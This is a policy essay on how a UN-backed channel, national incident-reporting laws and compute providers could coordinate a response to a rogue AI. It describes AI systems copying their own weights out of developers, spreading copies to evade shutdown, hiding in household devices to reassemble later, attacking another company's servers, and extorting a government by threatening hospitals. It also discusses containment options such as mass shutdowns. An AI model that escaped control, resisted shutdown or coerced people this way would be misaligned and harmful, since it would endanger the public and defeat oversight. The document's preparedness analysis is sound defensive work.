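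Remote deletion is the action a state is most likely to take alone, and the one on which the law is least settled. In 2018 Britain's attorney general argued that current law contains no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. France takes the opposite view and may treat an unauthorised intrusion into its systems as a violation. If the host state has broken a duty, for example by knowingly tolerating the attacks, Brazil could respond with proportionate countermeasures that would otherwise be unlawful, but it could not do so if the host government didn't know about the attacks. A country that acts quickly and alone may therefore have an excuse, but it won't know until afterwards whether others accept it. A treaty in which states consented to such action in advance would remove most of that uncertainty.

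### Five forms that "UN-backed" could take

The power of a "UN-backed" channel would depend on its form. It could be an office that can only forward messages or a committee that monitors binding orders. Truby's proposal could take at least five forms.

The Security Council can create committees and missions under Article 29. A committee on rogue AI could monitor compliance with a standing resolution and name the machines or accounts that states had to isolate. The Council's sanctions committees already keep lists of people and companies, but they work by consensus, so any of the 15 members can hold up a name. That process would be poorly suited to a list of servers that changed every hour.

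A network endorsed by the General Assembly would avoid the Security Council veto. National authorities and technical experts would run it, much as astronomers run the asteroid network, and the Assembly would ask states to use it. It could start within months because it would need neither ratification nor new powers. It could warn governments and pass on requests for containment, but governments would be free to refuse those requests.

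States could grant real powers to an agency created by treaty. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would coordinate states and help enforce "red lines" against uses such as weaponised or uncontainable AI. Chesterman expects states to remain the main enforcers because they have the coercive power an agency lacks.

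In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed an international body with exclusive control of atomic energy, from raw materials to power plants, and the Soviet Union rejected it. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower offered a more modest bargain, in which countries that gave up seeking a bomb would receive peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed four years later. An AI agency would need a comparable bargain, and a government with no advanced AI of its own may well ask what it would receive for opening its data centres to inspection.

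A framework convention would start with shared principles and add specific duties in later protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a core group of countries adopt a first protocol on public safety and security. This protocol would regulate AI in tiers. The riskiest permitted systems could run only in an international laboratory, and states would ban extremely risky systems until sufficient safeguards existed. A political council would make the main decisions. There would also be a scientific commission, an agency to monitor compliance, and a mechanism for settling disputes. The Club of Rome also supports a UN framework convention.

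The design is flexible, but the useful duties may take years to come into force. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and its Montreal Protocol two years later, which is about as fast as this method works. They adopted the climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding emission targets took effect only in 2005.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. Like the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the agreement is meant to work before control is lost, but any inspectors who already knew the locations of the large data centres would be very useful afterwards.

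Guterres proposed a more flexible mechanism, the Emergency Platform, in 2021. It would be a set of procedures, rather than a permanent institution, for bringing together governments, UN agencies, companies and others during a complex global shock. In a 2023 policy brief, he asked the General Assembly for standing authority to activate it and included large-scale disruption in cyberspace among his examples of possible shocks. The platform would coordinate the participants but would not give the Secretary-General power to command them.

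Governments agreed to less than the Secretary-General had asked for. In the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, they recognised his role in convening states and coordinating the UN system during complex global shocks. They asked him to consider ways to strengthen the response within existing authorities and in consultation with member states, but did not give him standing authority to activate a platform. The pact defines a complex global shock by its severe effects on a significant proportion of countries and people. Like Truby's definition of an AI emergency, this would leave out a rogue AI in its early stages.

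The Secretary-General can sometimes get similar authority during a crisis. On 17 September 2014, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told the Council and the Assembly that he intended to set up an emergency health mission for Ebola. Two days later, the Assembly asked him to go ahead. Burci and Quirin describe the mission's job as coordinating the UN bodies working in the outbreak area, and say it was neither a peacekeeping operation nor a political mission. An equivalent for AI could also begin within days, but it would lack rehearsed contacts at developers and compute providers unless somebody had built them beforehand.

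| Form | Powers in an emergency | Speed of creation | Exposure to the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council organ | Monitors the Council's orders and may list targets; binding force comes from the Council | 17 days for the terrorism committee; about seven months for the weapons committee | High, for its mandate and for any new binding order |
| Assembly-endorsed network | Warns, shares expertise and passes on requests; cannot order anything | Months, if willing national bodies already exist | None |
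| Treaty agency | Whatever its members grant, such as inspection or a duty to notify | Usually years; four for the IAEA after Eisenhower's proposal | None at its creation, but a major power can stay out; any appeal to the Council for enforcement is exposed |
| Framework convention | Few at first; binding duties come with protocols | Years; two more for the ozone protocol, and longer for the climate one | None, but states can refuse each protocol |
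| Emergency Platform | Convenes governments, agencies and companies; cannot order anything | Proposed in 2021 and still without standing authority in the 2024 pact; a one-off mission can start in days | None, if the Assembly authorises it |

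## How would it work with national governments and developers?

Whichever of these forms it took, the UN body would depend on companies and governments to supply information and carry out its requests. A warning would usually pass from the developer to a national authority and then to the UN. A containment request would go the other way, ending with an engineer who has access to the right machines. Several laws now require developers to report serious incidents, but none of the main ones requires the authority that receives a report to warn governments elsewhere in the world.

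### What developers must report, and to whom

The European Union has the most detailed reporting deadlines. Under the AI Act, a company that offers one of the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The Code counts a model copying its own weights out of the company as such a breach. Companies don't have to sign the Code, but those that refuse must show the Commission that they comply with the Act in another way. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little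 less afraid to report.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. A large developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. Zhang and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million in California and, for repeat violations, $3 million in New York, which a leading developer could easily afford.

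China has no reporting deadline specifically for rogue AI, but its general rules on cybersecurity incidents set much shorter deadlines than the Western ones. The Chinese rules would cover an AI that broke into or disabled a Chinese network.

| Jurisdiction | Whom the company must tell | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | In force; the deadlines come from the voluntary Code |
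| California | Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety authority if lives are at imminent risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York | State authorities | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| China | Provincial cyberspace authority, or the sector's regulator and the police for critical infrastructure | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | In force since November 2025 for serious cybersecurity incidents in general |
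| United States (federal) | Nobody | None | Bills stalled in Congress |

The deadlines start when a company learns of the incident. For the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, that was about a week after the break-in ended.

An American developer can be required to send the European Union a report within five days without having to send one to the US federal government. California's emergency office may forward what it receives to the federal government, but SB 53 doesn't require it to. Governments can't share information over an international line if they don't have it. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Project Syndicate commentary by Lee and Hedlin, makes this argument about the planned incident line between the United States and China, and the argument applies equally to a UN channel.

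No US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits the companies that signed it to find and fix safety problems, but it sets no deadlines and doesn't require them to notify a regulator. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is developing ways to report breaches and hacks, but it isn't a regulator, so another body would have to make its recommendations binding. The US government might also struggle to assess the reports it received. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, even though American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one.

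Lee and Hedlin see a gap in China between authority and expertise. The government can demand almost anything from a technology company, but several bodies share oversight of AI, including the cyberspace administration, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission and the science ministry. Many of the most experienced specialists work at private research institutes, which can't insist on seeing a company's best model or its internal logs. Lee and Hedlin want Beijing to bring its agencies together and give evaluators enough computing power. They want Washington to make testing mandatory and to give outside auditors a clear mandate and independence from the companies they audit.

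The argument is persuasive for a line that only governments can use. A UN channel could avoid part of the problem by accepting reports directly from developers and victims, even if Congress never passes a law. However, a developer's government may resent hearing about an incident from a UN office.

### China's emergency system

China has gone further than most countries in treating AI as a possible cause of national emergencies. In February 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues, a new national emergency plan listed AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas for mass monitoring and prevention. In April, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the country needed technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency work into prevention, early warning, response and recovery, a sequence officials have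 used for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics.

In September 2025 the Chinese standards committee TC260 issued an advisory guide that applies the same four phases to generative AI. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and it recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security failures, and they propose that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks.

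This system had a modest test in early 2026, after Chinese companies and local governments quickly adopted OpenClaw, an openly available AI agent. Central regulators then restricted it in state-owned companies and government agencies. The national computer emergency team warned that it might misread an instruction and delete emails or production data. The industry ministry's vulnerability database published a separate warning, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor the agent and shut down anything abnormal. The response was fast, but it came from at least three bodies, and a foreign duty officer would have had to guess which one to call. A single named point of contact for AI emergencies would solve that problem without changing who regulates what.

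Most other countries have less in place. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries on public evidence up to the end of August 2026. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation, and the report's contributors come from Chinese companies and Western universities. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries, at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Cross-border information exchange and joint exercises were among the clearest gaps. Because the assessment relies on public evidence, a government with a good but secret plan would score badly, although such a plan would also be of little use to a foreign caller.

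### Who controls the means of containment

Once somebody has decided that an AI must be stopped, the power to stop it lies with many organisations, most of them companies.

| Measure | Who can take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the servers that run the model | Developer | Copies are running elsewhere |
| Revoke passwords and access keys | Whichever company issued them | The AI has stolen or created others |
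| Shut down or isolate rented machines | Compute provider | The provider can't identify the machines, or refuses |
| Block traffic to known addresses | Network operators | The AI moves or finds another route |
| Freeze payments | Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges | The AI holds its own cryptocurrency or uses hijacked machines |
| Cut the electricity | Data centre owner or grid operator | Backup generators start, or hospitals lose power too |
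| Compel a company to do any of these | The state with jurisdiction over it | The law gives no such power, or the government won't use it |

The developer knows the system best but loses most of its control when a copy leaves its servers. After that, the compute provider matters more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providers watch their clusters for signs that a rogue AI is replicating and suspend its access to hardware. If the developer had already published the model's weights, as several leading Chinese companies do, it could not revoke access to the model, and anyone who had downloaded it could keep running it.

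*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives a detailed plan for choosing among such measures. It covers only catastrophes, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, so its cases are a small subset of those a warning channel would handle. It separates accidents from conflicts with an AI deliberately resisting its operators. In an accident, for example, thousands of AI agents might trade with each other faster than anyone can supervise, until they have drained a market or an energy supply.

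For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers like the rules that halt share trading during a crash. Companies and governments would install the breakers in advance. The breakers would act automatically, and people could reset them quickly. If a breaker failed, the system would disconnect. For an AI that resists, he recommends deliberate escalation. Each step would need approval at a higher level than the last and would stay in place until someone had verified that the threat was gone.

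The steps fall into three classes. Class 0 affects a single facility at most. Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for example by closing cloud regions or dividing networks. Class 2 shuts down power and industrial production on a large scale and could interrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. Under Gruetzemacher's rule, measures are justified only if the incident does at least as much damage as they would. He expects few cases to fall between Class 0 and Class 1, since an AI that has escaped one data centre has probably reached more than two or three.

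He treats containment as only half of the response. A contained AI might have split its weights among thousands of household devices and left behind a small program that monitors the news and would reassemble the AI once it detected that governments were reconnecting networks. This scenario is speculative, and the reassembled system would run very slowly, but it explains why he wants responders to remove the threat before they relax any measures, and why announcing success too early could be harmful.

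Gruetzemacher calls international coordination essential but acknowledges that he doesn't discuss how to achieve it. His distinction between circuit breakers and escalation suggests that a UN body could help with the former. Governments could agree on a circuit breaker's trigger before a crisis, much as they agree on technical standards, whereas national security officials would decide whether to escalate. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND simulations of that kind of decision, in which players formed a mock US National Security Council committee and advised the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One weakness of an international circuit breaker is that anyone who could fake the trigger could cause an outage in several countries.

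### Why acting alone would probably fail

A powerful country might think it could skip this coordination and deal with a rogue AI alone. Vermeer (2025) tests that idea for the United States in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study. He assumes that an AI has spread around the world and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat, then assesses three measures with global reach that the US government could conceivably take by itself at short notice.

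The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings weaken the pulse: metal siding with no windows reduces it tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The explosions could thus wreck the power grid that people need and leave many of the AI's servers working. They would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers.

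Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but hardly more practical, because it has no central switch and most of the companies that carry its main traffic are probably outside the United States. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks more vulnerable, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its top level are American, but local copies would keep most lookups working for about a day and an AI could use the numerical addresses anyway. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic without ending it, and responders would then have to search for the AI without the internet.

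Vermeer's third option is to release other software against the AI, either to use up the computing power it needs or to find and delete it. He thinks this is more likely to work, although nobody has built such tools. The software hunting the AI would have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it could find. But software capable enough to defeat the AI might have to be so independent that people could lose control of it as well.

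Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should coordinate before a crisis, and that the lack of a good remedy makes prevention more important. Gruetzemacher reviewed this study before publication and builds on it, so the two are not independent support for coordination. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre. His pessimism applies to an AI that is already everywhere, and he expects local measures to be better when responders know where the targets are. They will usually know this only early on, so the first hours are the most valuable.

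### One night, hour by hour

Suppose the Californian developer from the earlier example finds copies of its newest model on servers it doesn't control, this time in Ireland, Singapore and a third country whose government doesn't answer. It is 10 p.m. on Sunday in California, 6 a.m. on Monday in Dublin and 1 p.m. on Monday in Singapore.

The developer stops the model on its own servers and cancels every access key it has issued. The copies have their own weights, so they keep running. If nobody's life is at imminent risk, SB 53 would let the company wait 15 days before reporting the incident to California authorities. The UN body does not yet know about the incident, and it can affect this first half hour only if it has already persuaded the developer to call it.

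At 10.30 p.m. the developer rings the compute providers directly, which is the fastest route. Cloud contracts commonly let a provider suspend an account opened under a false name. The developer also rings the channel's duty officer, who sends all three governments the same description of the AI, with a code that proves the message is genuine. The duty officer is only relaying information, but a private company would do this badly, because a ministry would probably hang up on a stranger calling at dawn to claim that an AI has escaped.

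By 11.30 p.m. officials in Dublin and Singapore have rung back to verify the warning, and both providers have found suspect machines. The Irish machines share a cluster with a hospital group's booking system, so the provider wants a written order before it disconnects anything. Only an Irish authority can issue that order. The UN body can only forward the developer's evidence and add independent experts' opinion.

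At midnight Ireland and Singapore are ready, but the third government has not answered. If the two act now, the remaining copies of the AI may notice and scatter. If they wait, the AI may spread anyway. Suppose that each hour there is a 15 per cent chance that it spreads somewhere new and a 5 per cent chance that the third government answers. After four hours, the chance of an answer is about 19 per cent, but the chance of further spread is about 48 per cent. These figures are invented, and officials would not know the real ones, so they need a rule set before the crisis, such as waiting no longer than two hours for any government.

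Besides acting as a relay, the UN body could hold governments to the agreed time limit and set the minute when everyone who is ready should act. Otherwise Ireland and Singapore might each wait for the other, or one might act early and alert the copies in the other. At 12.30 a.m. both providers cut the suspect machines off from the network but leave them running, to preserve evidence that would be lost if they were powered down.

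The third country is harder to reach. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls that an American call went unanswered during the 2023 balloon incident and fears the same could happen in a politically sensitive AI incident. But the UN has other ways to reach a government that the developer lacks. It can wake the country's ambassador in New York, and in most developing countries it has a resident coordinator who knows the ministers.

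Responders may not need the government if they can reach the owner of the data centre. An American cloud company could probably switch off its machines in the third country from its headquarters, and the US government might be able to order it to. A local owner would be out of reach, but network operators abroad could still block traffic from the known addresses, and payment companies could stop payments for the servers. Neither measure would be fully effective, because the copies can move to other machines in the same country. Blocking the whole country would hurt its residents and might still fail. The UN body can circulate new addresses as the copies move and keep a record of every unanswered call. Another state could use that record as evidence if it later deleted the copies remotely and had to show that it had no alternative.

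By now a government may have asked the Security Council for a binding order, but an order won't make anyone answer the phone. California's 24-hour deadline, if it applies at all, expires at 10 p.m. on Monday, nearly a day after Ireland and Singapore acted. The EU's five-day limit expires on Saturday. If everyone had waited until reports were legally due, the channel would have had little left to coordinate.

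Suppose an Irish provider wants to reconnect its customers while Singapore is still looking for hidden copies of a rogue AI. A UN panel of experts could set a single test for whether a machine is clean, so that neither country reconnects too soon and lets the AI back in. But only the Irish authorities could keep the provider offline.

### What a developer would have to reveal

Governments would need to know which network addresses the AI was using, what its traffic looked like, and what it was likely to do when someone disconnected it. They would not normally need its weights or the details of its training. The channel could send the first kind of information to every government and share anything more sensitive only with a few vetted experts. The 1986 nuclear notification convention lets recipients use the information they receive freely unless the notifying country supplied it in confidence.

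Existing law protects some reports but also makes them harder to pass on. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that guarantees adequate protection. The Act has no comparable provision for a UN body, so officials in Brussels could hesitate to send a report through the channel even if Singapore urgently needed it. Governments should sign those agreements beforehand, because they would take too long to negotiate in an emergency.

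Companies would also ask whether the UN could keep information secret. In 2019 hackers broke into dozens of servers at the UN's offices in Geneva and Vienna. The UN didn't tell most of its staff, and the public learned of the breach from journalists in January 2020. A channel with the same weaknesses could leak a developer's secrets to its competitors and reveal to a rogue AI which of its copies the authorities had found.

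### Who pays for a wrongful shutdown?

Suppose the Irish machines were running a harmless copy that a customer had lawfully rented, and the hospital group lost a day of appointments. Protective measures have caused large losses before. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines sued for losses it estimated at $500 million. A compute provider will therefore want legal protection before it disconnects a hospital in response to a phone call.

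The provider's contract may limit what it owes its customers, and a government order would give it a better defence than a request would. The UN itself would be almost impossible to sue because national courts generally respect its immunity. An American appeals court did so in 2016, in a case brought by victims of the cholera epidemic that UN peacekeepers had brought to Haiti. If a UN body named the wrong machine, the customer's only realistic claim would be against the provider or the government that acted on the mistake. Both would therefore take longer to check the UN's requests.

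International law has some useful models for handling losses caused by a response to a rogue AI. After the Gulf War, the Security Council required all states to block claims by Iraq and Iraqi companies over contracts that the sanctions had disrupted. A similar clause would protect providers that obeyed a Council order about a rogue AI, but it would leave their customers without compensation. The 1969 treaty on oil spills is fairer to outsiders because it requires a coastal state that intervenes to compensate others for damage from measures that went beyond what was reasonably necessary.

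The best arrangement would probably protect any provider that acted in good faith on a verified request, and compensate its customers from a fund to which developers contributed in advance. Making the developer whose model caused the alarm pay for every mistaken shutdown would give it a strong reason not to raise the alarm, even though this would seem more just. Officials would be more willing to act if mistakes did less harm. Gruetzemacher makes this argument about much larger shutdowns, and wants governments to secure food, medicine and backup power partly so that leaders would dare to order drastic measures if they had to.

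### The gap between companies' safety policies

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on the dangers of their most advanced models. A typical policy names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and commits the company to stronger safeguards if its model acquires that capability. Some companies also promise to inform a government. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic promised to notify the US government about models that needed more than its second level of security, and Google DeepMind promised to share information with "appropriate government authorities" once a model reached a critical capability. These promises concern what a model can do, so a provider in Singapore couldn't use them to work out what to expect after a model escapes.

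In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that each AI company has planned only for its own decisions. He gives the example of a model that copies itself out of the company but fails to make itself more capable. This is plainly dangerous, yet no company's policy has an explicit trigger or response for it. The developer, the cloud companies and the government might each have a sensible plan that relies on one of the others to act first.

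Mengesha attributes this to incentives. A company that prepares for emergencies bears the whole cost, while everybody shares the benefit. Publishing its plans also leaves it less free to bargain with regulators or respond to competitors. In laboratory games about climate change, players who don't know where the catastrophic threshold lies contribute much less to avoiding it, even when all of them want to cooperate. He thinks AI companies face the same problem. The games are only an analogy, but AI companies have already failed to keep some voluntary promises. Eight of the 20 companies that promised safety policies at the 2024 Seoul summit had not published them when Zhang and colleagues checked, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

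Mengesha proposes a registry of emergency plans. A public authority would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. In the example above, it would discover long before Sunday night that the Irish provider needed a written order and that nobody in Dublin was on duty to sign one. Companies with good plans might get easier access to government contracts or public computing power, and those that failed to act when their own plans said they would could forfeit a bond.

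Mengesha is right to restrict who can read the files, because a rogue AI could learn from them exactly what its opponents intended to do. He would let a much wider audience see the scenarios. This suggests that a UN body should publish common scenarios and a standard form, while national authorities keep the completed plans. The UN could start on this without new powers. But national governments, especially the two where most of the leading developers are based, control the rewards and penalties that would make companies take the exercise seriously.

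## Who could speak for humanity to a rogue AI?

Nobody today has a mandate to speak for humanity to a rogue AI, and no existing office combines the authority, technical knowledge and practical power the job would need. Emergency plans still have to cover this role, because the AI may make contact first. According to the NUS Centre for International Law, Truby considers in an op-ed how diplomacy with a superintelligence might work, and warns that it could see humans as useful, irrelevant or obstructive. The AI might bargain if it found humans useful or hard to remove, but would have no reason to if it found them irrelevant.

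### Sending a message, making a promise and keeping it

In the earlier example, the AI emails a minister and offers the Irish hospitals' safety in return for its servers. She could answer within a minute, and no international rule would stop her. She needs very little authority to ask the AI to prove that it controls the network, but to promise to leave the servers on for a month, she must be able to commit the Irish government. Keeping that promise also depends on the compute provider, the electricity company, and every foreign agency that might try to delete the copy remotely.

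The person best suited to communicate with a rogue AI may not be the right one to make promises to it. One of the developer's engineers would probably ask the most useful questions but has no authority over Irish hospitals. The Irish government could make a promise about Irish servers and mostly keep it. But nobody in Brazil voted for that government, and a deal that left a dangerous AI running in Dublin would put Brazilians at risk too.

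| Candidate | Legitimacy | Knowledge of the system | Power to deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General | Broad but indirect, since governments make the appointment | Little without borrowed experts | Can arrange talks; cannot commit any state |
| Envoy appointed by the Security Council | Rests on the Charter, but 15 governments choose | Depends on the envoy's staff | Strong if the Council obliges states to honour the terms |
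| State where the system runs | Its own population at most | Good on local machines, poor on the model | High at home, low elsewhere |
| Developer | None beyond its owners and customers | The best of any candidate | Can make offers about its own servers and stored models |
| Elected or randomly chosen assembly | Potentially the highest, but no standing body exists | Little at first | None of its own |

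The Secretary-General's office has some experience of talking to a party that rejects the General Assembly's authority. In December 1954 the Assembly condemned China for imprisoning American airmen and asked Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld to seek their release. The communist government in Beijing had no seat at the UN and didn't accept the Assembly's verdict. Hammarskjöld flew there in January 1955 and presented himself as acting under the powers of his own office, rather than on the Assembly's instructions. China released the last 11 airmen that August. Hammarskjöld opened a conversation without claiming to bind anyone, and a Secretary-General could probably do the same with an AI, but would need somebody else's authority to make promises about, for example, servers in Dublin.

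A Security Council envoy could offer more, because the Council can oblige every member state to honour the terms, provided no permanent member vetoes the decision. But the AI would know that the Council could change its mind a week later.

The state where a rogue AI is running has the most practical control over the machines. But if copies were running in Ireland, Singapore and Brazil, all three governments could claim to speak for humanity and make incompatible offers.

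The developer knows how the model behaves and may hold records of thousands of conversations with it, but it also has a conflict of interest. A company facing lawsuits might accept terms that hid its mistakes, or try to recover a valuable model that the public would prefer nobody ever ran again. In an essay published by NUS in July 2026, Simon Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall argued that AI is too important for a few companies or powerful states to direct. It would be strange to accept that for ordinary regulation and then let a company negotiate for everyone in an emergency. The developer's staff should advise whoever negotiates but shouldn't choose the terms.

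No directly elected world assembly exists. A randomly chosen one is easier to create. In 2021, organisers of the Global Assembly selected 100 people from around the world by lottery to discuss climate change. An assembly of that size can't include one person from each of the UN's 193 member states, and if it matched the world's population, about 35 of its members would come from China and India. It would still depend less on governments than an envoy would, and ordinary people might have useful views on what nobody should trade away.

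The deliberations in 2021 lasted for months, so an assembly would be too slow to answer an email from an AI. But it could set limits on an envoy's mandate years beforehand. For example, it might forbid any promise that protected one country by exposing another to attack.

### What an envoy could legally sign

In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation when a government was responsible for harm to one of the UN's agents. The Court said yes in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). It held that the UN has international personality, meaning it can hold rights and duties of its own and act on them. The UN's rights depend on its purposes and functions, unlike those of a state, which has all the rights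 that international law recognises. The UN also has powers that its Charter doesn't mention if they are essential to its duties.

This gives the UN a good legal basis for talking to a rogue AI, since maintaining peace is one of its main functions. The judges added that the UN could not work effectively if it needed joint action by 58 or more foreign ministries. A supporter of a single envoy could make the same argument today. The judges also defined a UN agent broadly, as anyone, paid or not, whom a UN body has charged with helping to carry out one of its functions. The UN could therefore borrow an engineer from the developer for its team.

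The same opinion limits what that team could promise. In its summary, the International Court of Justice describes the UN as "certainly not a super-state". Legal personality lets the UN speak on its own behalf, but does not make it the representative of a member state such as Ireland, still less of eight billion people who have never been asked to authorise it.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), an envoy normally needs "full powers" to commit a state. This is a document in which the state's competent authority names the person who may represent it. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers don't need one. If anyone else signs without authority, the signature has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. An envoy who wanted to commit every UN member would need full powers from all 193, or a Council decision that made them unnecessary.

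Even a complete set of documents wouldn't produce a treaty with the AI. The convention covers agreements between states, and other international agreements also need parties that international law recognises. Governments have recognised international organisations and some armed groups for limited purposes, but never a computer program. The deal wouldn't be a contract under domestic law either. Software concludes millions of sales every day, but the contract is with the person or company that uses it. A rogue AI has no such person or company behind it, and it can't sue anyone who breaks a promise to it. A court would also be very unlikely to enforce a promise extracted by threatening a hospital.

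Governments could partly get round this in two ways. First, they could make the agreement with each other. Ireland, Singapore and the United States, for example, could sign a treaty promising each other to leave a particular machine running, and the envoy would tell the AI about it. Second, a government could make a public declaration. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although it had signed nothing. In both cases, though, only other states could complain about a breach, and they might well be glad that the machine had been switched off.

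### Rules for answering extraterrestrials

Scientists in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s, though they have never found a signal from another civilisation. In 1989 the International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental body, adopted principles for what researchers should do if they detected such a signal. One principle was to send no reply until "appropriate international consultations" had taken place. The academy left the procedure for those consultations to a separate agreement, as it explains in its 1996 position paper, *A Decision Process for Examining the Possibility of Sending Communications*.

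The academy's SETI committee proposed one in 1995. Its *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* called for interested governments and other qualified groups to discuss, in the UN's outer space committee and elsewhere, whether to send a message. They would aim for a consensus, and the General Assembly would then consider making the decision. Any message would be on behalf of all humankind rather than from individual states, and the public would see its content beforehand.

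In September 1996 the academy sent the proposal to all 63 countries on the UN committee. Michaud (1998), the former American diplomat who led the drafting, wrote in *Policy Issues on Communication with ETI* that some were interested but none had yet agreed to put it on the agenda. Each interested government apparently wanted another to go first. A country that proposed rules for negotiating with a rogue AI might also be embarrassed to go first, and its position would be harder if its own companies had built the AI.

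These principles do not bind governments. Bilder (2020), in *On the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI)*, calls the declarations "at best, soft law", meaning norms that people may respect but have no legal duty to follow. He expects most researchers to follow them out of professional responsibility, but thinks governments could pressure some into breaking them.

The latest version, the academy's *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), is dated 1 June 2026. It says researchers who confirm a detection should promptly inform the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General. They should cooperate with consultations through the UN and other broadly representative bodies, and nobody should reply until those consultations reach an outcome. The academy has again left the procedure for deciding on a reply to a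 separate agreement, and after 37 years nobody has settled it.

Even the wording of that rule was difficult. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) reports that an October 2024 draft was stricter than the 2010 version, and that the August 2025 draft offered softer alternatives. The September draft then included a request that researchers send no reply until consultations were complete. The SETI committee approved the final text by a large majority in a vote between December 2025 and January 2026, according to *A new version of the SETI protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026).

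In the press release *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Astronomy-based Search* (2026), the academy says that the decision to reply belongs to all of humanity and that the update involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners. Garrett and colleagues reported earlier that they had invited more than 350 people to comment on the August draft, and that 30 answered the main questionnaire. That may be enough for a scientific code of conduct, but it is very little support for speaking on behalf of humanity.

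International consultation is the part of the rule that matters most for AI, and it is vague. *SETI and Democracy* (2020) points out that the 1989 principles never explain what counts as one. Signatories to the 2010 version were to seek the "guidance and consent" of a broadly representative body, which went further than the other versions. The 2026 text doesn't mention consent, and it has no signatories, because the drafters preferred a collective standard to one that institutions would sign. If the consultations end in deadlock, the natural reading is that nobody replies. This does no harm when the other party is many light years away. Michaud saw no essential urgency in replying, and a message that American astronomers sent towards the star cluster M13 in 1974 will take about 25,000 years to arrive. But an AI that threatens a hospital may treat two hours of silence as a refusal.

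A code of conduct for astronomers covers most of the people who could reply to a message from another star, because few people control a transmitter that can reach one. But anyone with an email address might hear from a rogue AI. Publishing a message in advance, as the 1995 draft required, would also show the AI what governments were prepared to concede. It would be better to publish only what an envoy may never promise. Those limits would give the public some control and make the envoy's refusals easier to believe.

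Even who holds the job can be unclear. In September 2010, several British newspapers reported that the UN planned to appoint Mazlan Othman, a Malaysian astrophysicist who ran its outer space office, as its ambassador to aliens, and she had to deny it. A rogue AI could fake such an appointment more convincingly, including video of the ceremony, so governments should name any envoy long before an emergency.

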